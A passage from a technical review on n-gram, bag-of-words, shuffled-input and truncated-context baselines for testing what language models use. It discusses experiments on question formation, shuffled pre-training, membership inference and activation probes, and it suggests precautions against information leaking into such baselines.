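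Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment to find out which statistics did the work. With 9,643 utterances from the same recordings and their own 100 pairs, they got 87 correct. They then compared the word pairs in each question. "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" differ in only three pairs each, and the model gave them these probabilities, here on a common scale:

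| Question | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | who is: 134.84 | is crying: 0.04 | crying hurt: 0.03 |
| Ungrammatical | who crying: 0.04 | crying is: 7.18 | is hurt: 0.03 |

Five of the six pairs never occurred in the recordings. Interpolation gave each of them a probability based only on the frequency of its second word, so "is crying" and "who crying" got the same value, as did "crying hurt" and "is hurt". The two questions' probabilities therefore differ only because "who is" is more probable than "crying is", which makes the grammatical question about 19 times as probable.

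Reali and Christiansen's template put "who is" or "that is" at this point in every grammatical test question. Of the model's 87 correct choices, 80 depended on one of these word pairs. The recordings contained "who is" 12 times and "that is" 23 times, but never in a relative clause like "who is crying". They came from sentences like "Who is in there?" and "That is a rose." The model succeeded because the English relative pronouns "who" and "that" happen to be the same words used for asking questions and pointing things out.

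Kam and colleagues then changed the sentences so that this accident could not help the model. They first labelled relative pronouns as separate words, then replaced them with "the". They also tried two other kinds of English question and a set of Dutch questions, for which they trained the model on Dutch speech to children. The last column of the table gives a further calculation that splits the ties evenly.

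| Questions | Correct | Wrong | Tied | Correct with ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original type | 87% | 13% | 0% | 87% |
| Relative pronouns labelled separately | 18% | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| Relative pronouns replaced with "the" | 18% | 37% | 45% | 41% |
| "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 35% | 15% | 50% | 60% |
| "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% |
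| Dutch questions (40 pairs) | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% | 39% |

The model's success clearly did not carry over to other questions that follow the same rule, with the partial exception of the wagon questions. Kam and colleagues count the model's 35% score on these as a failure, but when it did choose an answer, it was right 35 times out of 50, which is better than guessing.

The original 96% is good evidence that a learner could pass the test without representing clauses, but weak evidence that children could learn the rule from word pairs, because the pair that decided the result had nothing to do with the rule. Reali and Christiansen also tested neural networks, but on the same type of question, so the networks' success was not evidence that they had learned the rule either. Kam and colleagues did not claim that more powerful statistical models would fail, but they recommended that anyone who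 reports such a success also identify the evidence that produced it.

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested this more broadly in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*. Their test questions use auxiliaries like "will" and "did" and cover three kinds of relative clause, with 500 pairs for each. They trained transformers (the type of network behind most current language models) and 5-gram models on the same collections of speech and simple text, which were roughly the scale of a child's experience. From one version of each collection, they removed every sentence that directly demonstrated the rule.

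With 10 million words of this filtered text, the transformer chose correctly in 55.7% of pairs and the 5-gram model in 60.7%. When Yang and colleagues put such sentences back at their natural rate, about 0.2% of the text, the transformer scored 55.0% and the 5-gram model 51.5%. The 5-gram model's five-point lead is not reliable, since such a small edit reversed it. But the comparison does weaken their conclusion that above-chance scores are a sign that transformers extract hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence. For these questions, a model that uses only the four preceding words did at least as well on the same filtered text.

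At 100 million words, the 5-gram model averaged 57.5% and the transformer 51.9%, but which model did better depended on the type of question. On questions like "Will the man who did read the book leave?", the transformer scored 57.7% and the 5-gram model 47.2%. On questions like "Will the man who the boy did see leave?", the transformer scored 47.9% and the 5-gram model 62.2%. The two models evidently used different cues.

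Larger models do much better. GPT-2, which has the same design as the transformers in the experiment but learned from 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7%. GPT-5.4, a much newer OpenAI model, scored between 97% and 100% on the three types, although Yang and colleagues asked it which sentence was grammatical instead of comparing probabilities. Neither result has a matching baseline, because the 5-gram models were built from far less text. An index like infini-gram would make it possible to count short sequences in a corpus the size of GPT-2's and test how close an n-gram model comes to 78.7%.

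### Matching predictions token by token

Comparing two models' predictions at every token of ordinary text gives much more data than a test score and shows whether the models make the same mistakes.

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. He then tried to reproduce its predictions with 378 rules based on counts from the same stories. Each rule uses up to seven preceding tokens and can keep each one, drop it, or let any token stand in its place. For example, one rule might count what follows "the tired dog", while another counts what follows "the", any word, and "dog".

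For each token in 100 new stories, Nguyen picked the rule whose predictions were closest to the transformer's. He measured closeness with the variational distance:

d(p, q) = ½ Σ | p(y) − q(y) |

The sum is over all possible next tokens *y*. The distance is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same and 1 when they have no overlap. The closest rule and the transformer had the same top prediction for 78% of tokens, or 79% with a different distance measure. For a larger transformer trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%. The two also made some of the same errors, such as predicting "play" after "Roxy loved to" when the next word in the story was "climb".

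These figures do not mean that a 378-rule model could predict 79% of what the transformer does, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction, and his method does not identify in advance which rule will fit. An ordinary n-gram model has to choose its rule without seeing that prediction. A single backoff rule, which always uses the longest matching context of up to seven tokens, agreed with the transformer on only 56.7% of tokens in TinyStories and 43.9% in Wikipedia.

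Some of the difference on TinyStories comes purely from choosing the rule afterwards. When Nguyen allowed only ordinary n-grams but picked the best length for each token, agreement rose from 56.7% to 65.6%. The remaining 12 points came with the rules that skip or replace tokens, which add flexibility but also more options to choose from.

Nguyen recognises that a set with one rule for every word in the vocabulary, each always predicting its own word, would agree with any model 100% of the time. He answers that such rules would usually be far from the transformer's full set of probabilities. The average distance to the closest of his own rules was 0.27, compared with 0.47 for the backoff rule, so the larger set does fit better. He still calls the results "descriptions, not explanations".

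He also found that, during training, the transformer's predictions first moved closer to all the rules. They later moved away from rules with four or fewer tokens of context while still approaching those with six or seven. An n-gram baseline may therefore describe the same network well at one stage of training and badly at another.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found this pattern in a much wider range of models. They analysed 1,418 copies of models saved at different points in training, with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. The models included transformers and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. They calculated n-gram probabilities with infini-gram and Stupid Backoff, and compared these with the models' probabilities for tens of thousands of words in sentences absent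 from the training data.

In their main analysis, Michaelov and colleagues used a regression to predict the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word from three quantities: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. Early in training, the influence of frequency grew. It then fell while the influence of 5-gram probability rose, and finally both levelled off. All three model designs went through these phases. When the three were trained on the same text in the same order, their predictions also correlated with each other at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards.

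According to the paper's abstract, the three quantities explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' behaviour. That figure comes from the early peak in the influence of word frequency, when the share was between 86% and 98%, depending on the model. The share then fell sharply, most of all in the largest models, but never below half. It fell as those models began to do better than smaller ones on standard benchmarks. So n-grams explain the most when a model can do very little, and less as the abilities that people want to explain appear.

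Even the later figure of one half reflects more than n-grams. One of the three quantities compares a word with the average meaning of its whole context, which is closer to a bag-of-words model. Any good predictor of ordinary text must also correlate somewhat with n-gram probabilities, because they reflect how often phrases actually occur.

The 2025 results add to Nguyen's by making it less likely that the move from short sequences to longer ones is specific to transformers, although the Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and little training. They also show that the counts can come from a large corpus other than the model's own training data, since switching corpora hardly changed the regressions. This is useful because many developers do not release their training data.

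### Feeding a model text made from word pairs

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) measured how well trained networks predict text generated by an n-gram model. A bigram generator picks each token using only the one before it, so its output has the same token pairs as real text, in the same proportions, but is otherwise as random as possible. A network that relies only on token pairs should predict this text about as well as any model can, while one that also relies on sentence structure and topic should do worse, because the text has neither.

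The researchers generated the text themselves, so they know its true probabilities, as with Lasri and colleagues' artificial language. They can therefore calculate exactly the lowest average loss that any model can expect, which is 2.89 bits per byte for text generated from single-token statistics and 2.04 for text generated from token-pair statistics.

Belrose and colleagues tested saved copies of Pythia, a family of transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on text generated from the single-token and bigram statistics of its training data, the Pile. The loss on both kinds of text fell steeply to a low point between training steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The low point came earlier for the single-token text. This order fits the idea that networks first learn word frequencies, then pair frequencies, and then regularities that make them worse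 at predicting text based only on pair frequencies.

The second fall probably happened because the larger networks had learned to work out from the text so far what kind of text it was, an ability known as in-context learning. Late in training, the largest model's loss on bigram text decreased from the beginning of each sequence to the end. A model that had returned to fixed bigram statistics would do equally well throughout. Belrose and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. Some of the smaller models got worse again on bigram text late in training.

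Text from a bigram model is gibberish, so a network may have a high loss on it partly because the input is unfamiliar, as in a test-time ablation. A low loss is also ambiguous once the network can adapt to the input, so the results are easiest to interpret early in training.

For a more direct test of what a network uses, Belrose and colleagues edited pictures of one class to match the simple pixel statistics of another, such as average brightness at each point. Early in training, the networks often assigned an edited picture to the class whose statistics it now had. One network did this with more than 40% of the pictures, compared with 10% expected from guessing. This shows that the statistics affect the network's answer, whereas a low loss on generated text shows only that the network can do without other information.

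### What high agreement leaves open

Much of ordinary text is easy to predict. Liu and colleagues found that their ∞-gram model was good at completing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases and names, but bad at recalling facts, such as which name should come next. If a full model and an n-gram model agree on 95% of 600 easy tokens but only 25% of 400 harder ones, they agree on 67% overall. Yet any claim about knowledge or reasoning probably concerns the 400 harder tokens. Correcting the total for chance agreement helps only partly. Reporting agreement separately for the tokens that matter to the claim is more informative.

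The meaning of agreement with an n-gram model also depends on n. In Liu and colleagues' test, the ∞-gram model was right more than 75% of the time when at least 15 preceding tokens matched the corpus. A match of that length can cover a whole sentence, so the model isn't ignoring distant words. Its accuracy suggests that the test text repeats the training text, not that short sequences are enough. A claim about short sequences requires a fixed limit on n, such as 5.

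This distinction helps reconcile two findings about model size. Michaelov and colleagues found that the predictions of larger models move further from those of the shortest n-grams. Liu and colleagues had models of different sizes continue a text by always choosing the most probable token. The larger models agreed slightly more with the ∞-gram model and produced longer matches with the corpus, which Liu and colleagues interpret as more memorisation. Larger models can therefore depend less on word frequency while repeating more of their training text.

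Agreement with an n-gram model also cannot show how a network reaches its prediction. After "once upon a", a transformer might predict "time" because it has stored that phrase, or because it recognises the start of a fairy tale. Separate evidence suggests that some networks do something like n-gram prediction internally. Michaelov and colleagues cite work that found bigram circuits, parts of the network that predict the next token from the current one, in Pythia models. These circuits persist throughout training but seem to become less effective. Researchers had to look inside the networks to find them, and the circuits do not account for everything the networks do.

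A check that takes less work is to look for cases where a short window gives the wrong answer. In "The dog that chased the postmen", the next word might be "was", to agree with "dog". A 5-gram model predicts from only the last four words, "that chased the postmen", which favour "were". Changing "dog" to "dogs" cannot affect its prediction. If the change makes the full model switch from "was" to "were", the full model is using a word outside the 5-gram window, however often the two models agree on other text.

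## Bag-of-words and shuffled-input baselines: whether order matters

Bag-of-words and shuffled-input baselines use words from the whole passage but not their order, which is the opposite limitation to that of n-gram models. If such a baseline scores nearly as well as the full model, the test probably does not require word order. This conclusion is only safe if the baseline received no information about order, and in the best-known experiment it received some.

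### What each construction removes

The cheapest baseline of this kind is a linear classifier on word counts. It gives every word a weight, multiplies the weight by the number of times the word occurs in the text, and adds up the results:

score = b + Σ w(word) · count(word)

The sum is over the vocabulary, and the model learns the weights and the constant *b* during training. It predicts one label if the score is above 0 and the other if the score is below 0.

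Very common words can swamp the raw counts, so researchers often use TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) instead. A common version is:

TF-IDF(word, text) = count(word in text) · log( N / number of texts that contain the word )

N is the number of texts in the collection. If "the" appears in all of 1,000 news reports, each mention counts for log 1, or 0. If "bandage" appears in only 10, each mention counts for log 100, or 4.6 with natural logarithms. TF-IDF changes how much each word counts but adds no information about order.

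A linear classifier also ignores combinations of words. Suppose it has to label four short reviews as positive or negative: "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad". It cannot get all four right, because "not" would need a negative weight to turn "good" into a negative review and a positive weight to turn "bad" into a positive one. The task does not require word order, since each review contains a different set of words. A full model may therefore beat a linear bag-of-words model by combining words, without using their order.

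Transformers process the tokens of a text in parallel, so they usually need position embeddings, lists of numbers that mark each token's place. Without them, a model such as BERT can still combine words but treats every ordering of the same tokens alike, as in Lasri and colleagues' experiment. In models like GPT-2, removing the embeddings does not remove all information about order, because each token receives information only from the tokens before it.

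Shuffling changes the text but not the network. Researchers can shuffle all of the input or only part of it, as O'Connor and Andreas did with distant context, and they can keep small groups of words together.

| Construction | What the baseline can still use |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on word counts or TF-IDF | Which words occur, and how often |
| Transformer without positions | Words and their combinations anywhere in the passage |
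| Words shuffled within each sentence | Which words share a sentence |
| Groups of two to four words shuffled within each sentence | Which words share a sentence, and the order inside each group |
| Words shuffled across several sentences | Which words share a passage |
| Words drawn at random from the whole corpus | How common each word is overall |

### Pre-training on shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) used these constructions to study why pre-training works so well. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, before fine-tuning on a particular task. They pre-trained copies of RoBERTa, a version of BERT with 125 million parameters, on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia articles. One copy was trained on ordinary text, and others on text in which the words of each sentence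 were randomly reordered so that none kept its original place.

They then fine-tuned every copy on ordinary sentences and tested it on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and PAWS, where the model must decide whether two sentences made of nearly the same words mean the same thing. The averages below cover PAWS and the six GLUE tasks scored by accuracy. In QQP, the model must decide whether two questions are equivalent. MNLI, like SNLI, uses a premise and a hypothesis.

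| Pre-training | QQP | MNLI | PAWS | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 91.3% | 86.1% | 94.5% | 88.7% |
| Groups of four words shuffled within sentences | 91.4% | 83.8% | 94.3% | 87.3% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 91.0% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 85.3% |
| Words shuffled within windows of 512 tokens | 90.2% | 77.6% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| Ordinary text, no position embeddings | 87.8% | 63.4% | 57.2% | 71.0% |
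| Words drawn at random from the corpus | 85.6% | 71.9% | 58.6% | 70.1% |
| None (random starting weights) | 81.5% | 65.7% | 56.6% | 67.3% |

Shuffling the words within pre-training sentences lowered scores by only 3.3 points on average. Pre-training on ordinary text added just over 21 points compared with no pre-training, and pre-training on shuffled sentences added 18, or 84% as much. Sinha and colleagues concluded that pre-training succeeds mostly because models learn which words tend to occur together, and much less because they learn grammar. They also suggested that the tests might be too easy. QQP is certainly a poor measure of what pre-training adds, because a model without any scored 81.5% on it.

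The models could also have learned about word order during fine-tuning, which used ordinary sentences. To check this, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning data too. Accuracy fell only slightly on QQP and on QNLI, a question-answering test, but it fell noticeably on the others. So word order does help on most of the tests, and the models were learning some of it during fine-tuning.

A test without fine-tuning produced a much larger gap. The models had to choose between a singular and a plural verb in sentences with a distracting noun, such as "postmen" in "The dog that chased the postmen". The ordinary model chose correctly 91.2% of the time and the shuffled one 59.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. On a second set of sentences, the scores were 88.1% and 70.7%. On a third, with many words replaced by random ones of the same type, the two models were about equal, but results varied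 a lot between training runs. Shuffling had therefore made the model considerably worse at grammar, though the tests with fine-tuning had barely shown this.

Trained probes also missed much of it. One probe predicted which other word in the sentence each word depends on. It scored 80.4% using the ordinary model's activations, 69.3% using the shuffled model's, and 74.2% using activations from the model trained on randomly drawn words. The last model cannot have learned grammar from its text, so most of its score must come from what the probe learned from its own training examples.

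### How order got back in

The shuffled model still had some information about word order. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) examined the same models in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* and found three ways this information had leaked into the shuffled text.

The most important leak of order information came from shuffling words before splitting them into tokens. RoBERTa's tokeniser might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". If researchers shuffle whole words first, these pieces stay adjacent and in order wherever the word ends up. A network can learn from them that neighbouring positions belong together.

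Some adjacent word pairs also survive shuffling by chance, especially in short sentences. When no word may keep its place, "dog bites man" has only two possible shuffles, "bites man dog" and "man dog bites", and each preserves one of the two original pairs. In an unrestricted shuffle of *n* words, each pair has a 1/*n* chance of surviving, so on average 5% of the pairs survive in a 20-word sentence.

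The last leak comes from sentence length. Only long sentences have a thirtieth word, and long sentences tend to use different words from short ones. For example, short sentences are more likely to contain "thank". A word's position therefore carries a little information about which words to expect, even when the order is random.

Ravishankar and colleagues tested these explanations by training small models on 100,000 sentences. In a model that has learned about distance, the embeddings of different positions show a regular pattern of similarity. This pattern was strongest when they shuffled the words before splitting them into subwords, weaker when they shuffled afterwards, and absent when they drew all the words at random from the corpus. A pattern returned when they drew the words for short and long sentences from two different distributions, which supports the explanation based on length.

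They also trained a probe to tell which of two words came first in an ordinary sentence, using activations from the full-size models. With 2,000 training examples, it scored 81.5% on the normal model, 66.0% on the shuffled one and 50.4% on the one without position embeddings. With 10,000 examples, its score on the shuffled model rose to 71.8%.

These scores are weaker evidence of a leak than they seem, because a model with position embeddings receives each word's position as input. The probe may be recovering that position after it has passed through the network, which could happen even if the model had learned nothing about English word order. An untrained network with position embeddings would be a useful control.

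In a more convincing experiment, Ravishankar and colleagues added random position embeddings to the model without positions just before fine-tuning it. Across five GLUE tasks, the only improvement was a small one on MNLI, which random noise also produced. Fine-tuning evidently did not provide enough data for the model to learn to use positions from scratch. The model pre-trained on shuffled text must therefore have learned to use them during pre-training, which would only have happened if positions in that text were informative.

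This also affects how to interpret two rows in the table of GLUE and PAWS results. The model without position embeddings lacked them during both pre-training and fine-tuning, so its low scores reflect missing word order at both stages. The model with words shuffled across 512 tokens gained only about half as much from pre-training as the ordinary one. It may have done worse because the shuffling mixed words from different sentences, or because shuffling across such a long window keeps far fewer of the original word pairs together.

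### Tests that need more order

Ravishankar and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on harder tests from WinoGrande and SuperGLUE, a successor to GLUE. Some questions use sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." To work out who "he" is, a model has to identify who did the explaining, which in English depends on word order.

On six of the eight tests, the shuffled model lost 8.1 points on average, compared with 3.3 on GLUE. On WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50%, the ordinary model scored 62.9% and the shuffled one 55.7%, so shuffling removed more than half of the gain over guessing. The losses were largest on a reading test called ReCoRD, at about 12 points. Both WinoGrande and ReCoRD were filtered to remove questions that models could answer from superficial cues, which probably helps explain the large gaps.

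The 8.1-point average loss excludes two tests on which shuffling made little difference. Ravishankar and colleagues describe the other six as more sensitive to context, but they separated the two groups after seeing the results. Across all eight tests, the average loss is about 6.5 points. The size of the loss also depends on the measure used. On MultiRC, one of the two excluded tests, shuffling lowered the score by 1.6 points on the measure used for the average, but it reduced the share of questions with every part right from 21.9% to 15.0%.

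Pre-training on text scrambled this way did lower scores on Sinha and colleagues' tests by only 3.3 points. But this doesn't show that pre-training needs no word order, because the scrambled text kept some and fine-tuning supplied more. A full-size model trained on text shuffled after tokenisation, then fine-tuned on shuffled examples, would be a much stricter baseline.

*Word Order and World Knowledge* (Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2024) later tested the same models on 4,815 analogies such as "Beijing is to China as Washington is to the USA". The shuffled models again scored only slightly differently from the ordinary model. But so did the model trained on randomly drawn words, which could not have learned from its training data that Beijing is in China. There must have been some other way to find the answers, perhaps through multi-word names, which Sinha and colleagues had kept whole.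 The small gap between the shuffled and ordinary models is therefore poor evidence that a model can learn facts about the world without word order.

### A checklist for leaks

These problems suggest several precautions for anyone who builds a shuffled baseline:

- Train one baseline on text shuffled before tokenisation and another on text shuffled afterwards. The order of word pieces leaks into the first, while the second loses whole words as well as their order. The cost of losing word order alone probably lies between the two.
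- Draw a new random order for every sentence. Sinha and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so every sentence of a given length had the same rearrangement, which a network might learn to undo. They retrained the model with varied seeds and found little change on most tests.
- Count how many original word pairs survive, and report results for short sentences separately.
- Remove capital letters and punctuation that mark a word's place. "bites man. Dog" still shows which word came first and which came last.
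- Shuffle within windows of a fixed length to break the link between sentence length and word choice, and check what else the longer window removes.
- Shuffle the fine-tuning and test data as well, unless the claim is only about pre-training.
- Test the finished baseline on the pairs of sentences about a dog and a man biting each other, where it should score 50%.

The last check is the most useful because it can detect a leak that nobody thought of. It works only if the fine-tuning examples also contain no order information, since the baseline could otherwise learn the task from them.

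### When a model puts the words back

Shuffling a trained model's input can lower its score simply because the text is unfamiliar. But a strong model may reconstruct the original text, in which case shuffling removes very little information.

OpenAI's GPT-4 could already do something similar in 2023. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, scrambled the letters inside every word of 418 sentences from recent news. One began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs", which GPT-4 restored to "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters". GPT-4 reduced the edit distance from the original sentences, meaning the number of single-letter changes needed to recover them, by more than 95%. Other models did much worse when all the letters in a word were scrambled.

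Cao and colleagues also asked questions about the scrambled text. GPT-4 answered more accurately with the original text than with random letters, and it kept 87.8% of that gain when the text was scrambled. An experimenter who assumed that the scrambling hid the text would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 hardly needed the text to answer the questions. The words stayed in order, so the experiment does not show how well a model can restore word order.

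In the more recent *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) did scramble the order of meaningful units, using 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Each expression has only one acceptable order, whereas an ordinary sentence may have several. They gave 12 models each of the 23 wrong orders of every expression and asked for the right one. Picking one of the other 23 orders at random would succeed about 4% of the time.

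No model restored more than 31.1% when it answered directly. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 20.1% to 62.2%, the best result, when it wrote out its reasoning first, but most of the other models gained much less. The models often explained the meaning correctly while getting the order wrong, because the four characters are usually enough to identify the expression. Failing to restore the order therefore does not show that shuffling removed the meaning. Kang and colleagues ran these tests between October 2025 and January 2026, so the percentages are best read as a lower limit for current models.

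Longer shuffled sentences are harder to restore. In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) took small GPT-2 models trained only on shuffled English and fine-tuned them on 100,000 pairs of shuffled and original sentences. On transcribed speech, with about 12 words per sentence, the model for fully shuffled text restored about 23% of the sentences exactly. On books, with about 47 words per sentence, it restored almost none, though its output was still fluent English.

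Sinha and colleagues point out that a model that unscrambles a sentence can at best find its most likely order, whereas syntax concerns the actual order. Given the words *bites*, *dog* and *man*, a good guesser will produce "dog bites man", which is wrong if the original sentence was "man bites dog". If a test contains mostly predictable sentences, a strong model may therefore pass it on shuffled input. Pairs of sentences with the same words but different answers avoid this problem, because a model can't tell which sentence the shuffled words came from.

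Models' internal activations also provide some evidence that shuffling has a real effect. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses activations to measure how far two models agree about which sentences are similar. Agreement was 0.47 when both models received the same 750 sentences. It fell only to 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, but to 0.22 when one received the sentences with their words scrambled, about the same as with plain word lists (0.21). In the first layer, agreement was nearly as high with scrambled sentences as with intact ones, and the difference grew in later layers. If the models had internally reconstructed the original sentences, agreement should have recovered in those layers.

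Chen and colleagues required an immediate answer, which stops a strong model from writing out the restored text first. Researchers can also ask the model, in a separate run, to restore each shuffled test item. If shuffling lowers the model's accuracy only on the items it can't restore, the test may still depend on word order.

### Guessing the training data without looking at the model

A bag-of-words classifier can also serve as a baseline for methods that are claimed to extract information from a model. The classifier has no access to the model and uses only the texts in the test.

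Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a text was in a model's training data. People use it to look for copyrighted books or test questions that leaked into training. A typical method measures how well the model predicts the text, on the theory that it better predicts text it was trained on. To evaluate a method, researchers collect texts that were in the training data ("members") and texts that were not ("non-members"), and check whether the method can tell them apart.

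Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate the two groups without using any model. On eight published datasets, their simple classifiers beat the best reported attacks. They used bags of words, dates mentioned in the text, or rare short sequences that occurred mostly in members. Where a classifier needed training, they tested it on examples held out from that training. Here are four of the datasets:

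| Dataset | False alarms allowed | Members found by best attack | Members found without the model | What separates the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% | Events before 2017 or after 2022 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% | A change in the format of the preface |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% | Characters that translation software rarely produces |
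| Scientific papers from adjacent months | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% | Changes in topic |

On WikiMIA, checking whether a text mentioned any date from 2023 onwards found 52.3% of the members, which beat the best attack. The Gutenberg dataset shows how hard it is to avoid such differences between members and non-members. Its creators had matched the books' publication dates, but the website had changed formatting details, such as the ending of a link from ".htm" to ".html". Even without the formatting, Das and colleagues found 16.6% of the members from the books' text.

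The blind bag-of-words classifier outperformed the attacks by widely varying margins, with a lead of less than one percentage point on three of the eight datasets. The comparison was also uneven, because the classifier learned from labelled members and non-members, while many attacks apply a fixed formula to the model's predictions. The attacks may still extract some information from the model, but a high score on these datasets is not evidence that they do, since someone with no access to the model could score higher.

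The remedy is to choose members and non-members at random from the same collection before training. Das and colleagues recommend the Pile, whose creators kept an official test set out of the training data, and two newer collections that also have random splits.

In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) repeated the comparison with a TF-IDF classifier. On WikiMIA, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.970 without using any language model. On MIMIR, a dataset based on the Pile's own split, it reached 0.646, and a check of dates scored 0.556, close to chance. The lower scores on MIMIR support the recommendation to use random splits, but 0.646 is still too high for two groups that should differ only by chance. One possible cause is that MIMIR excludes texts that overlapped too much between the two groups, which could have left the non-members slightly unusual.

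To address the remaining difference, Maricato tested whether combining an attack with the blind classifier improved on the classifier alone. The attacks sampled many continuations of a text from the model and measured how similar they were to each other or to the real continuation. The best combination using similarity among the samples raised AUROC by 0.016 (95% confidence interval −0.021 to 0.046). Comparison with the real continuation added 0.009, and that interval also included zero. This is a better test than comparing the two methods' scores, because a weak attack could still provide information that the words of the text do not.

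A test gives clearer evidence if the blind classifier, which only sorts texts into two groups, cannot pass it. Maricato took 500 documents from the Pile's training data, each with an email address or telephone number, and gave Pythia-6.9B the text just before it. In 83 cases (16.6%), at least one of 32 samples contained the exact address or number, and the model did not produce it after text from a different document. The model may still have worked out some addresses from a name earlier in the document, and testing it on similar documents from outside the training data would help to check this.

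### A probe that beat word counts

A bag-of-words baseline can also strengthen a claim by failing. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. The training examples were about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o, such as a worried message about negligence on a construction site and an angry one about where to have dinner.

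Artificial examples like these tend to contain words that give away the label. GPT-4o's first attempts had this problem, so McKenzie and colleagues changed how they generated the texts and removed those with the most misleading words. A bag-of-words classifier still labeled 88.9% of the training data correctly, using words like "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "minor" and "whiskers" for low stakes. A high score on more texts from the same source would therefore have been weak evidence that the probe detected anything except vocabulary.

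The more informative test used six datasets from other sources, including medical notes, social media posts and conversations with chatbots. The best probes averaged an AUROC of about 0.92. McKenzie and colleagues also trained a TF-IDF classifier on the same artificial texts as the probes, choosing the best of several simple designs, and it did far worse on the new datasets. Evidently, what the probes learned carried over to new kinds of text much better than what the classifier learned.

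The probe's advantage over the TF-IDF classifier need not come from word order. The classifier learned about words only from the artificial texts, so it could not connect "haemorrhage" with "emergency" unless both appeared there. The probe could draw on what Llama had learned from a vast amount of text about which words have related meanings. It might therefore beat the classifier by responding to dangerous-sounding words in general, without using anything else about the conversation.

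McKenzie and colleagues found signs of such a response. Their probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted "emergency". A better-matched baseline would average Llama's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the network combines it with its neighbours. A classifier trained on that average would have much of what Llama has learned about individual words, but no information about their order. If the probe outperformed this classifier on the six new datasets, that would be much better evidence that the probe uses how the words fit together.

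## Baselines that see less of the input: short contexts, missing questions and missing images

Researchers can withhold part of the input instead of scrambling it. For example, they can remove everything more than 100 tokens back, the question above a list of answers, or the picture that a question is about.

### The last *k* tokens

A truncated-context model predicts each token from only the *k* tokens before it. With *k* = 4, it receives the same input as a 5-gram model, but as a neural network it can also generalise between similar phrases. Comparing a long-context network with a truncated-context network of the same kind therefore isolates the effect of the missing text better than comparing it with an n-gram model.

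To measure how much context matters, researchers calculate a model's average log loss when it sees only the last *k* tokens, with *k* set to 5, 10, 20 and so on, and plot the loss against *k*. The curve usually falls steeply and then flattens. Every point should cover the same target tokens, which means leaving out those with fewer than the largest *k* tokens before them in the document.

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, plotted perplexity against context length for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. They trained it normally on two small collections, one of newspaper articles and one of Wikipedia articles, and shortened the context only at test time. The last 150 tokens were enough to bring perplexity within about 1% of its unlimited-context value on the newspaper articles, while Wikipedia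 took 250. They summarised this as an effective context of about 200 tokens. The curve kept the same shape when they changed the network's size and other training settings.

A cut-off stricter than 1%, or about 0.01 in log loss, would give a longer effective context. The effective context is also an average, and words differ widely. Removing text beyond the last 50 tokens made no difference to predictions of frequent words, but predicting rare words required more than 200 tokens, and predicting determiners such as "the" required only about 10. Because the context was shortened only at test time, Khandelwal and colleagues treat their losses as upper limits on those of a network trained on short contexts.

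Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect on the LSTM, but replacing them with random words did affect it. O'Connor and Andreas later found that shuffling distant text removed 84% of the benefit a transformer got from it. The two results differ less than they seem to, because that benefit was only a few hundredths in log loss, which is hard to see on a curve that covers all context lengths. Transformers may also make better use of distant word order than LSTMs.

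Researchers can instead train a separate model for each context length. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) reports that, in such an experiment on TinyStories, longer contexts lowered the loss but widened the gap between the loss on training text and on fresh text. Measuring loss on training text would therefore exaggerate how much a long context helps.

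### Finding the tokens that need more

Suppose a longer context lowers the average loss on 1,000 tokens by 0.20. Every prediction might have improved slightly, or 950 might be unchanged while the probability of the correct token rose from 0.01 to 0.5 in the other 50. A claim that the model follows the plot of a story would concern those 50 tokens, so researchers need to compare the short-context and long-context predictions token by token.

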